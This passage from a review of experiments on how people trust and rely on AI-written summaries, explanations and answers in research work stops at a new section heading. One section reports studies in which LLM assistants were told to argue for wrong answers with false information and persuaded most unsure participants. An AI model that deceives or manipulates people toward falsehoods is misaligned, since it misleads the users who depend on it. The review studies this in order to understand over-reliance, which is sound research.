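3. The researcher clicks on one part, and the papers regroup around it. Clicking on the contribution, for example, groups papers by the kind of contribution they make.
4. The researcher selects some papers and asks for an assessment. For a contribution, the software matches the limitations that authors admit to with the work that has since addressed them. An idea that tackles only solved limitations counts as incremental, and one that tackles an open limitation counts as new.
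5. The software suggests a rewrite, which the researcher can accept, edit or ignore. It also flags any part of the idea that no longer fits, and can regroup the papers around the new version.

LitPivot uses GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 for these steps. Seventeen researchers (14 PhD students, a postdoc and two people from industry) tested it. Each spent 30 minutes developing a set idea with LitPivot and 30 minutes developing another with a text editor and a chatbot that answered questions about papers they selected. Both tools offered the same 100 or so papers. Participants rated their ideas on a seven-point scale before and after each session.

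| Rating of own idea | Change with LitPivot | Change with chatbot | Difference (95% interval) | p, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +2.29 | +0.47 | 1.82 (0.63 to 3.01) | 0.016 |
| Usefulness | +0.53 | −0.76 | 1.29 (0.32 to 2.26) | 0.037 |
| Feasibility | +0.88 | −0.35 | 1.23 (−0.01 to 2.47) | 0.152 |

Participants also rated their understanding of the literature at 5.71 out of seven after using LitPivot and 3.88 after using the chatbot (p < 0.001). In the IdeaSynth trial, by contrast, people felt about equally confident in their grasp of the literature with either tool. The LitPivot participants selected a median of seven papers with LitPivot and three with the chatbot, though selecting a paper for software to analyse doesn't mean they read it.

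Two of LitPivot's developers rated how well each finished idea drew on the literature, without knowing which tool had produced it. The LitPivot ideas averaged 5.18 and the others 2.59. But participants included half of LitPivot's assessments word for word in their text, so these scores partly measure how well the software uses papers to support an argument, and don't show what participants could have written alone.

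The fall in usefulness ratings with the chatbot may not be a failure, because learning about a field often makes an idea look worse. In an earlier LitPivot interview, a researcher who had felt strongly about a project found three similar papers and began to question its novelty. LitPivot suggests a way around each problem like this, which helps, but it could also leave people happier with their ideas without knowing the field any better. A few questions at the end, such as which paper came closest to the idea and what that paper left open, would have shown whether the higher ratings reflected knowledge.

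### Few trials test what people know

Few trials test researchers' understanding after AI-assisted reading, and most of those cover one paper at a time. *TableTale* (2026) tested 24 early-stage researchers' comprehension of paper excerpts, and *Connecting the Dots* (2026) gave 56 engineering undergraduates a quiz on a single paper. Both studied interfaces that link parts of a paper, rather than tools that summarise many papers.

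In *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* (2025), 46 junior researchers practised reading papers critically and answering questions about them. Some got feedback on their answers from one LLM discussion partner, some from several, and the rest got only fixed reminders, such as to check whether they had missed anything important. Average scores on tests of this skill, taken before and after the training, rose by 0.67 points with one partner, 0.43 with several and 0.16 with the reminders. The difference between these gains has a p-value of about 0.012, which is suggestive by the strict standard for new claims. Because the readers did their own reading and thinking before the AI responded to what they wrote, the result is not evidence that reading an AI's summary works as well.

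Huang, Long and Pi (2025) registered a larger trial, *The Impact of Generative AI on Research Productivity*, that would randomize more than 400 economics students to write research proposals with or without AI. It was due to finish by the end of December 2025, but in February 2026 the registry still listed it as in development and had no results. Graders would score the proposals for logic, grammar and overall quality, not for what the students knew about the literature. A final round, in which some students who had used AI must work without it, comes closest to a test of understanding. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being*, a registered trial with PhD students and junior economists, runs until June 2028 but measures paper counts and well-being rather than understanding.

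### Chatbots against web search

The biggest experiments on learning from AI answers used the general public. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with 10,462 people in total. In the basic version, participants were randomly assigned to learn about an everyday topic from a chatbot or an ordinary Google search, then wrote advice on it as if for a friend.

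Depth of knowledge was harder to measure. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, Melumad and Yun combined participants' reports on their own learning with human judgements and software analysis of the advice they wrote. Chatbot users reported shallower knowledge than web search users. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) adds that 1,501 evaluators, who didn't know where the advice came from, found the chatbot users' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. The gap remained when both groups had seen the same core facts, so missing information can't fully explain it. In one experiment the chatbot also linked to its sources, but only about one person in four clicked on any.

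Melumad and Yun argue that a search makes people open pages, compare them and piece an answer together, while a summary has already done this for them. But advice depends on effort as well as knowledge, so someone who learned just as much from the chatbot but cared less would also write worse advice. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice, and that people with a real stake might behave differently. A factual quiz would separate knowledge from effort better.

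Other experiments with students have had mixed results. *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) found that students who investigated a scientific question with an LLM used less mental effort than those with a search engine, but went into less depth. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that undergraduates with access to AI did better on later tests taken without it, although the gain had shrunk a week later. Its control group had no AI, whereas the other two studies compared AI with web search. An AI tool may well teach people more than they would learn without it but less than they would learn by searching.

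The result of the web-search experiments might well carry over to scientists, because comparing papers that disagree is a large part of learning a field, and an AI summary removes most of that work. But specialists already know the main findings and arguments, so they can relate a new result in a summary to what they know. They also care about the answer and can tell when something looks wrong. The effect is probably smaller when scientists read in their own field and most likely to hold when they read in a neighbouring one, where summaries are also most useful to them.

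### The illusion of understanding

In *Nature* in 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that AI can make scientists believe they understand more than they do. All scientists depend on knowledge held by other people, and it is easy to mistake access to that knowledge for understanding it. An AI system that answers every question fluently makes this mistake easier. Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, scientists mistake the AI's explanation for their own understanding. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, they think they have considered every hypothesis when they have considered only those suited to AI tools. In the illusion of objectivity, they see AI as neutral, though it reflects the views in its training data.

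HealthExec's *3 ‘illusions,’ 3 ‘visions’ that AI-using researchers need to know to avoid* traces these illusions to the roles that scientists imagine for AI. One is the "oracle", which they imagine can read tirelessly and digest everything competently, so they may trust it to survey a literature.

Psychologists have tested the first illusion, though not on scientists reading AI summaries. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises two of the experiments. In one, people thought they understood how bicycles and zips work until somebody asked them to explain. In the other, people who had seen explanations of an AI system's decisions felt they understood the system but were bad at predicting its decisions in new cases.

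Melumad and Yun's results don't clearly show the illusion. Their chatbot users wrote worse advice but also reported learning less, so they seem to have had some idea of what they had missed. The LitPivot trial shows that researchers felt better informed, but not whether they were. Demonstrating the illusion requires measuring, in the same people, both how much they think they understand and how much they do. An experimenter could give some scientists an AI summary and others the papers, ask everyone to predict their score on a test, and then give the test. If the AI group overestimated its score by more than the others did, that would support Messeri and Crockett's claim about explanatory depth. No published trial appears to have done this with practising scientists.

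On objectivity, Lahlou and colleagues' contrasting reviews are good evidence that an AI summary can have a slant nobody asked for, but they don't show that scientists believe such summaries are neutral. The claim about breadth is more about which questions scientists ask than how well they understand what they have read.

### How researchers check summaries

At least some researchers are far from trusting everything AI tells them. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (Gautam and Choi, 2026) reports on 15 researchers, mostly PhD students, who thought aloud while using AI to explore a literature. They used Research Rabbit, which maps papers by their citations and similarity, and Elicit, which summarises papers using LLMs.

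All 15 participants had workarounds for not knowing how the tools chose or summarised papers. Many trusted a paper more if they knew the author's earlier work, and otherwise looked at its methods, citation count and journal. Eight checked names, years and citations by hand, sometimes more than once. Ten used AI only for low-stakes tasks such as getting a first overview. One participant, for example, started with an AI overview but went to the papers' methods and figures for the details.

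Checking names and citations is a good way to catch a reference that doesn't exist, but it does little against the overstatement that Peters and Chin-Yee measured. A summary can overstate a real paper's conclusion while getting its author, journal and year right. To catch that, the researcher has to compare the summary with the paper's own conclusion. The participants probably also checked more than usual because somebody was watching. Most of Melumad and Yun's participants, who had less reason to be careful, didn't click on any links.

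Checking also depends on what the researcher already knows. Many of the PhD students had learned to review a literature before AI tools were common, so they had knowledge to check the output against. An associate professor in the study worried that students would not have that knowledge. Lahlou and colleagues call this a paradox, since producing a good AI-assisted review takes expertise that comes from reading the literature, which is the work AI was supposed to reduce. It is still unknown whether researchers who start out with AI summaries acquire that expertise more slowly. *A Grey Literature Review of Graduate Students' Research Practices and Skills* (de Freitas, Alves and colleagues, 2026) lists the effect of heavy LLM use on how people gain and keep research skills as a question for future work.

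## Does trusting AI less make people rely on it less?

The researchers in Gautam and Choi's study checked authors, years and citations by hand, which does little to catch a claim that the cited paper doesn't support. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for catching such errors. It splits an LLM's answer into separate claims and shows the evidence for each one in the source papers. The 26 NASA researchers who tried it trusted the LLM less than when they had ordinary source links, but they kept about as much of its writing.

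### Checking an answer claim by claim

Before anyone uses the tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lists the claims in each paper, paragraph by paragraph, and the software finds the sentences that support them. When a researcher asks a question, Gemini writes an answer, breaks it into claims, and matches these with the claims from the papers. A side panel shows the matched claims in teal and, in red, relevant claims from the papers that the answer left out.

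In tests on two sets of labelled claims, the extraction found 62 per cent of the claims in one set and 88 per cent in the other. If the tool flags a claim as unsupported, the researcher can't easily tell whether the LLM invented it or the software missed the evidence.

The comparison version worked like a commercial chatbot. It highlighted sentences in the answer, and clicking on one brought up the source passage.

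Participants were scientists and research engineers, and all but two had an advanced degree. Each did two tasks of about 20 minutes, one with each version, in random order. Both tasks began with a draft of about 300 words that Gemini had written about four papers on Mars exploration. In the first task, they improved a comparison of the four papers. In the second, they improved a defence of one paper against reviewers, as if they had written it. They could question the LLM about the papers throughout. Martin-Boyle and colleagues turned away anyone who already knew the papers well.

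The researchers scored reliance by how much of the draft survived. After removing common words such as "the", they counted the words a participant had added, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version, and subtracted the result from 1. Changing 50 words out of 200 would give a score of 0.75, and changing nothing would give 1.

| Average score | Source links | PaperTrail | p |
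|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the LLM (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.53 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |

Trust fell by 0.44 standard deviations, and the p-value is suggestive by the strict standard for new claims. Reliance and confidence barely moved.

With 26 people, though, the study could easily have missed a real change in reliance. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that it would reliably detect only a drop of about 0.15 to 0.20. Participants changed about 27 per cent of the draft with source links, so they would have had to change at least half as much again with PaperTrail for a drop to show up reliably. The data are compatible with reliance falling by about 0.1 or rising by about 0.15.

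The study's design also made a change in reliance hard to detect. PaperTrail annotated the answers in the chat window, but the reliance score was based on edits to the draft in another window. Although the same model wrote both, a participant who saw that an answer had left something out still had to check whether the draft left it out too. Nobody judged the edited texts, so the participants who edited most may have fixed errors or only changed the wording.

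Martin-Boyle and colleagues dropped 12 of the 38 people who finished, for rushing through without using the tools, typing gibberish or giving up on the slow software. Those are sensible reasons, but people who rush may also be those who rely on an LLM most.

### Why did participants keep the text?

Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that learning a new interface in 20 minutes left people little time to edit. Participants' comments support this. More than half mentioned the time limit, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." The software also took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, which another participant called "excruciatingly slow".

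The second explanation is that people trusted PaperTrail itself. If they expected it to warn them about problems, they could leave the text alone while doubting the LLM that wrote it. Carelessness would produce the same reliance score, because it also leaves the draft unchanged.

The third possible explanation is that the tool made some people more trusting and others less, so the changes in their behaviour cancelled out. Reliance scores did vary more with PaperTrail (a standard deviation of 0.29 against 0.21), which fits this explanation, but trust scores varied about the same amount with both versions.

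Some of the lost trust may also have been annoyance with the software. In both versions, people who found the software harder to use trusted the LLM less, with a correlation above 0.7. Participants found PaperTrail cluttered, and although the questionnaire asked only about the LLM, they may not have separated their opinions of the two.

With source links, people who trusted the LLM more also edited less (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail the correlation was 0.06. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the claim-by-claim evidence removed the connection between general trust and reliance. The difference between the two correlations is borderline significant by a rough test, and it is the most striking of dozens in their tables, so the finding is tentative.

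### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A larger experiment found that source links do affect people's behavior. PaperTrail's comparison version already had links, so that study could only test the effect of adding claim-by-claim evidence to them.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, began by watching 16 people answer factual and mathematical questions with ChatGPT. In nine of the 13 cases where ChatGPT's first answer was wrong, the person ended up agreeing with it. The participants then tried the same questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. Their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in eight, but they changed their answer in only three.

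Participants did better when they opened sources. For example, one was calculating how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and the participant accepted its answer until they saw the mistake by checking the sources.

In the main experiment, 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a made-up AI system. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test had got right, so that participants would need help. They varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations once (a 2 × 2 × 2 design). Theta was therefore wrong half the time, but the researchers didn't tell participants this or whether their own answers were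 right. Participants could open Theta's links but had promised not to search for answers themselves.

Kim and colleagues counted how often participants' final answers agreed with Theta's:

- Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers.
- Sources increased agreement with right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced agreement with wrong ones.
- Explanations that contradicted themselves reduced agreement with wrong answers, compared both with consistent explanations and with no explanation.

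The result for contradictions is less certain than the other two because the contradictions weren't assigned at random. ChatGPT contradicted itself in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and those three may have differed from the rest in other ways. In the earlier study, ChatGPT told someone that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and also that each had hosted twice. A reader can tell that something is wrong with those statements without knowing anything about the Olympics.

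Attitudes changed differently. When a response came with an explanation, sources or both, people felt more confident, rated its reasoning higher and wanted to ask fewer follow-up questions. Sources made people more satisfied overall but less likely to follow wrong answers. A satisfaction questionnaire would have shown much the same effect for explanations and sources.

The participants were members of the public answering quiz questions, and one link can be enough to answer a question about Brazil's population. A researcher checking a synthesis of four papers needs many links and has to judge whether each passage supports the sentence that cites it, so providing sources may have less effect in that kind of work.

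### Do reasons help people spot wrong answers?

Many AI systems now show some of the reasoning that led to an answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether seeing this reasoning helps people who can follow the subject but can't solve the problem themselves. The participants were high-school graduates recruited online. Each judged eight AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

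Participants were randomly assigned to five versions, with 25 people in each. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four groups also saw either the model's full reasoning text, a summary of that text, an explanation of why the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
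| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Explanation of why it is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest, at 47.3 per cent, among people who saw no explanation, and between 40.9 and 43.9 per cent in the other groups. Full reasoning text made people more willing to accept right answers but didn't change their acceptance of wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning text and one-sided explanations raise false trust.

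The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but chance could easily produce that gap, since each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. Palod and colleagues recommend two-sided arguments because acceptance of wrong answers fell by seven points, but by a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. Two-sided arguments are still worth testing on more people, since they were the only version that clearly improved the figures in both columns.

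Whether people found an explanation helpful was a poor guide to its usefulness. Those who found the full reasoning text helpful accepted 87 per cent of the answers and judged 56 per cent correctly. Those who found it unhelpful accepted 36 per cent and judged 67 per cent correctly. This comparison wasn't randomized, and some people may have called the reasoning unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

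Participants also said how familiar each problem was. When they thought they might solve it with more time, they judged 47 per cent of answers correctly without explanations and 64 per cent with arguments on both sides. When they said they already knew the answer, they did best without explanations, judging 80 per cent correctly. These subgroups are small, but it makes sense that an explanation helps most when someone partly knows the subject.

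### Assistants that are always wrong

The participants in those two studies never learned whether the AI was right. Four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) show how much such feedback matters.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an LLM, which argued for whichever answer the experimenters had assigned. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the assistant always disagreed with the participant. Jones and colleagues measured how often people switched to its answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

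In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about, with confidence averaging just over 20 per cent. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent.

| Fifth question | Told the correct answers? | Switched, after four right arguments | Switched, after four wrong arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
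| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on the assistant that had been wrong. Without feedback, its record made no detectable difference, as the gap between 38 and 48 per cent could be due to chance. Even with feedback, 61 per cent of unsure participants accepted the answer of an assistant they had just seen fail four times in a row. Only participants who were confident and had received feedback mostly rejected its answer, and 21 per cent of them still accepted it.

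Some of the 61 per cent were right to switch, because on the fifth question in the first two experiments even the unhelpful assistant argued for the truth about half the time. People with no idea of the answer might also switch at random, and Jones and colleagues estimate that chance alone would make about 40 per cent of unsure participants switch. The 48 per cent figure for confident participants without feedback is more worrying, because they would switch by chance only about 3 per cent of the time and the assistant's fifth answer to them was always wrong.

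Each figure in the table comes from roughly 35 to 60 people, so the 61 per cent could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-40s to the mid-70s. The unsure and confident participants also came from separate experiments. But in the third experiment, Jones and colleagues assigned feedback at random and confirmed the pattern from the first two.

In both experiments, most people followed the unhelpful assistant even though they rated it worse than the helpful one in exit questionnaires. In the first experiment, where people got feedback, they rated its reliability at 2.5 out of seven, against 4.1 for the helpful assistant. They knew that it was usually wrong, but most still followed it on a question they couldn't answer themselves. In the second experiment, without feedback, people still suspected that the unhelpful assistant made more mistakes (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but 89 per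 cent switched to its answer, compared with 90 per cent for the helpful one.

People could sometimes recognise bad arguments. In the third experiment, participants without feedback sided with the assistant in 81 per cent of early disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. But rejecting a false argument did not make them more careful in later conversations, perhaps because nobody had confirmed that they were right to reject it.

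Much of the persuasion came from the conversation itself. In the third experiment, 42 per cent of people who had a conversation with the assistant switched answers on the last question, compared with 17 per cent of those who saw only a one-line message stating its answer. People seem to weigh a fluent argument against the evidence that its author is unreliable.

Trust started high, although Jones and colleagues had expected it to start low and grow as the assistant proved helpful. In the first conversation of the first experiment, participants sided with the helpful assistant in 80 per cent of disagreements. Feedback mostly lowered this share for the other assistants. For the unhelpful assistant, it fell from 56 per cent in the first conversation to 35 per cent in the fourth.

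In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to GPT-5 and others to a person with the same instructions. Participants sided with the AI more often than with the human advisers (83 per cent against 65), and a good record increased their reliance on the AI far more. In the last disagreement, they sided with the AI 90 per cent of the time if it had always been right before, and 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 per cent. Participants knew both only as "an advisor", although 94 per cent of those who had talked to the AI guessed what it was.

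### The unsure researcher

A researcher exploring an unfamiliar literature is probably more like Jones and colleagues' unsure participants than their confident ones. This is an inference, because the participants were undergraduates and online workers answering set questions, and nobody has run the experiment with researchers asking about a field new to them.

People ask an AI about a neighbouring field because they don't know it, so they have no firm answer of their own. They also get little feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that people often consult AI about matters where the truth emerges late or never, or is hard to separate from many other causes. If a summary misstates a finding, a referee may object a year later, or the project may fail without anyone tracing the failure to the summary. If the comparison holds, researchers in this position are closest to the group in which about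 nine in ten people switched.

These experiments differ from ordinary chatbot use in important ways. The assistants had instructions to win the argument by any means, including false information, and they never changed sides. Ordinary chatbots have no such instructions and are right much more often. The conversations averaged little more than a minute, little depended on the answers, and participants had to promise not to look anything up. A scientist can open the cited paper and get the kind of feedback that was withheld from participants.

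Today's AI tools may be more like the helpful assistant. In the first experiment, after arguing for the right answer four times, it argued for a false one with 24 of the unsure participants, and 23 of them switched. Feedback didn't protect them because it had all been good until then. People who use a literature tool that is right nearly every time learn to trust it in the same way, so they don't look for its rare mistakes.

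An easy substitute for feedback is to ask the tool about papers one already knows well and count its mistakes. This gives a researcher some record of the tool's accuracy, but a tool can do well in a large, well-documented field and badly in a small, related one.

### Telling people that AI wrote it

A label saying that a text is AI-generated is a simpler cue than claim-by-claim evidence or a record of mistakes. If people distrust AI writing, the label should make them go over the text more carefully. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 297 authors, who each edited three computer-science abstracts for an imaginary conference.

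The abstracts came from 45 papers published in 2024. Half of the authors edited the original abstracts, and half edited versions that GPT-4o had written from extracts of the same papers. In each half, some authors learned who had written the abstract and others didn't. All could consult the extracts but couldn't copy text out of the editor, which made it harder to hand the work to another AI. They earned $15 for taking part and another $15 if a randomly chosen one of their abstracts won over at least two of three reviewers.

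The 159 reviewers, mostly graduate students, compared each edited abstract with the published one without knowing whether AI had been involved. They scored the edited abstract from 0 to 100, where 50 meant the two were equally good. Hazra and colleagues counted any score above 50 as a vote to accept.

| Abstract written by | Author told? | Average edits (characters) | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
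| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

When authors didn't know an abstract's source, they edited AI-written abstracts less than human-written ones (p = 0.03). They also rated the AI-written abstracts as more readable, and the more readable an author found an abstract, the less they edited it.

The AI label did not make people edit more. Authors who knew that AI had written the abstract made slightly fewer changes on average than those who didn't know, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.18). The paper's conclusion says the opposite, that authors edited AI abstracts more when they knew the source. Among authors who said they would use AI for writing, those who knew the source edited clearly less (p = 0.03).

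The human label had a larger effect, reducing edits by 62 characters (p = 0.045). Perhaps people hesitate to rewrite an expert's prose. The test treats the abstracts as independent even though each author edited three, so the true p-value is probably higher.

Authors' comments about AI don't match these averages very well. Hazra and colleagues interviewed six of them afterwards, and one who had edited text labelled as AI-generated said, "I still double check anything from AI." That person may well have done so, but people may also find it easier to feel watchful than to find something to change in a smooth paragraph.

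Participants' experience may have affected their editing more than knowing whether AI wrote an abstract. Those with doctorates who didn't know the source edited AI abstracts more heavily than human ones, the reverse of the overall pattern (p = 0.012). They may recognise weaknesses that less experienced writers mistake for polish. Most participants were students recruited through an online research site, so this result comes from a minority of the sample.

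Reviewers accepted about the same share of abstracts in all four groups. The largest gap was between AI abstracts whose authors knew the source (77.3 per cent accepted) and those whose authors didn't (70.6 per cent), and it was not significant (p = 0.081). Hazra and colleagues suggest that knowing the source led authors to edit in a way that improved the abstracts. The amount of editing can't be the reason, because authors who knew the source made fewer edits, and abstracts with more edits were more likely to be accepted.

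Light editing wasn't necessarily over-reliance, since it was sensible for an author to leave a good paragraph alone. Nobody had planted errors in the abstracts, and Hazra and colleagues had checked the extracts for accuracy. The experiment shows how much of an AI's text people keep, but not whether they would notice a false sentence in it.

### Readers who know and readers who guess

Labels affect readers as well as writers. In *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026), 69 people with a background in machine learning, most of them with doctorates, judged abstracts of papers that predate ChatGPT's release. Each abstract had three versions: the original, one edited by the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, and one the same model wrote from the paper's text. Half of the readers knew which version they were reading, and half had to guess.

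Readers identified the source correctly in 35 of 98 cases, about what chance would produce (33). They recognised only three of the 33 abstracts the LLM had written from scratch and thought 20 were entirely human-written. Their reasons were often sensible but wrong. For example, one reader took complicated phrasing in a human-written abstract as a sign of AI.

Readers then rated how far they trusted each abstract and the research behind it, on a scale from −2 to +2.

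| Version | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, LLM-edited | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| LLM-written | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosing the source of an abstract raises trust, even when an LLM wrote all of it. For the fully LLM-written abstracts, though, average trust was nearly the same whether readers were told the source or had to guess. It was significantly above zero only among readers who were told, but that doesn't show that the two groups differ. Trust in the other two versions did appear to rise with disclosure. Among readers who had to guess, beliefs about the source made no clear difference to trust.

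After rating one version, readers saw all three and picked a favourite. Among those who knew the sources, 55 per cent chose the AI-edited version, compared with the 33 per cent expected if people had no preference. Those who had to guess the sources showed no clear preference. Both groups read the same texts, so the labels probably explain the difference. People seem to like the idea of a human author with an AI editor, and one participant wrote that such abstracts "seem consistently better" than what either could produce alone.

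Akpinar and colleagues call these choices "behavioural trust", but they are closer to opinions than to reliance, because picking a favourite abstract carries no risk and no reader went on to cite a paper or build on its findings. Readers were also less likely to pick whichever version they had just examined in detail (22 per cent against 33), because close reading turned up faults that a glance at the others didn't.

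### Which cues changed behaviour?

People changed their behavior most usefully when a cue was about the specific answer they were reading and they could act on it immediately. Examples were a link to a page that contradicted Theta's answer and an explanation that contradicted itself. Learning about an assistant's past mistakes also helped, but much more so for people who had their own answer to use instead.

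Explanations also changed behaviour, mostly by making people more willing to accept the AI's answers, including wrong ones. A developer who saw only that reliance rose after adding explanations might call that a success.

PaperTrail's evidence changed participants' attitudes without measurably changing their editing. Similarly, participants who got no feedback on a bad assistant became suspicious of it without measurably changing their behaviour. The AI label on Hazra and colleagues' abstracts had little effect on either attitudes or behaviour. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, highlighting changed behaviour without a measurable change in attitudes. A trust questionnaire can therefore miss a change in behaviour or suggest one that hasn't happened.

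A general warning may do less than any of these. Jones and colleagues told participants that the advisor might not always be correct and asked them to think critically. Without feedback, about nine in ten of the unsure participants still switched to its answer. The warning may have done some good, but everyone in those experiments read it, so there was no unwarned group for comparison.

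## What happens when the AI is wrong?

Jones and colleagues tested people on set questions and told some of the AI assistants to argue for wrong answers. Checking published research is closer to a scientist's ordinary work, and there the AI makes mistakes without being told to. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) had social scientists look for errors in published papers with and without ChatGPT. Teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many serious errors as teams without it.

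### Checking published papers with ChatGPT

Between February and November 2024, Brodeur and colleagues held seven one-day events for 288 researchers, from master's students to professors. They randomly formed teams of about three people who preferred the same statistical software and were attending in the same way, in person or online. Then they randomly assigned the 103 teams to three conditions:

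- 33 teams worked without AI.
- 35 "AI-assisted" teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked.
- 35 "AI-led" teams had to do everything through ChatGPT. They could upload the paper, data and code, but had promised not to read them.

Both AI groups had paid accounts that ran GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and took an hour's training first.

Each team received a published paper with its data and code. In seven hours, the team had to reproduce a few key results by running the original code, find errors in the code and data, and propose and run up to two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a finding holds under a reasonable change of method. An error counted as major if it could affect the paper's claims. Each event included two papers with errors that the organisers had already found but not made public.

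| Team average | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Ran at least one good robustness check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

The AI-led teams did worst on every measure. The rules partly explain this, since hardly anyone would normally check a paper without reading it.

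The AI-assisted teams did about as well as the unaided ones on everything except major errors. ChatGPT had little room to help with reproduction, because the organisers had chosen results that they could reproduce themselves by changing little more than file paths. In focus groups held the following spring, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work. On average, though, their teams had taken 11 minutes longer than the unaided ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

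The difference in major errors has a p-value of 0.049 in a simple comparison and 0.006 after adjustment for team size, skill and event, and the adjusted value just misses the strict 0.005 standard. A few teams probably account for much of the difference. The number of major errors found by unaided teams had a standard deviation of 2.57, well above the average of 1.70, and unaided teams that used the Stata software found significantly more major errors than every other group.

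Brodeur and colleagues also measured the share of known errors each team missed. AI-assisted teams missed only about 4 percentage points more than unaided teams (interval −5 to 14). Across all conditions, teams missed about 85 per cent, so the task was hard with or without AI.

### Was it over-reliance?

Over-reliance on AI could explain why the teams found fewer major errors. For example, a team might ask ChatGPT to check the code, learn that some labels are untidy, and move on without reading the section that contains the real mistake. The skilled mammogram readers that Requarth describes may have become less careful in the same way.

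The AI-assisted teams didn't report more false errors than the others, so ChatGPT wasn't leading them to problems that didn't exist. They found slightly more minor errors (p = 0.44) and fell furthest behind in finding errors in the regression analysis (p = 0.07), though both differences could be chance. Spotting a regression error often means comparing the code with what the paper claims to have done.

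However, among the AI-assisted teams, those that sent ChatGPT more prompts tended to find more errors, though again the differences weren't significant. The teams may also have lost time to writing prompts. Brodeur and colleagues add that unaided researchers may have tried harder because their professional pride was at stake, while those with AI could leave some of the responsibility to it. All participants became co-authors of the study regardless of how well they did.

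The experiment therefore shows that using ChatGPT probably had a drawback, but not why. Brodeur and colleagues have published the teams' conversations with ChatGPT, so someone could check, for each known error, whether ChatGPT had described the faulty code as correct, failed to flag the error, or never been given the code. Only the first would clearly be a case of people following wrong advice.

The models were also old by the time the study reached a journal in May 2026. It first circulated in January 2025 as *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*. Newer systems can write, run and fix code without a person relaying messages, and *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports success at the task most AI-led teams failed. The 37 per cent is best read as a 2024 result. It is harder to guess how a better model would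 affect the gap in major errors, since it would point out more of them but also give people more reason to stop looking.

### Counting references to papers that don't exist

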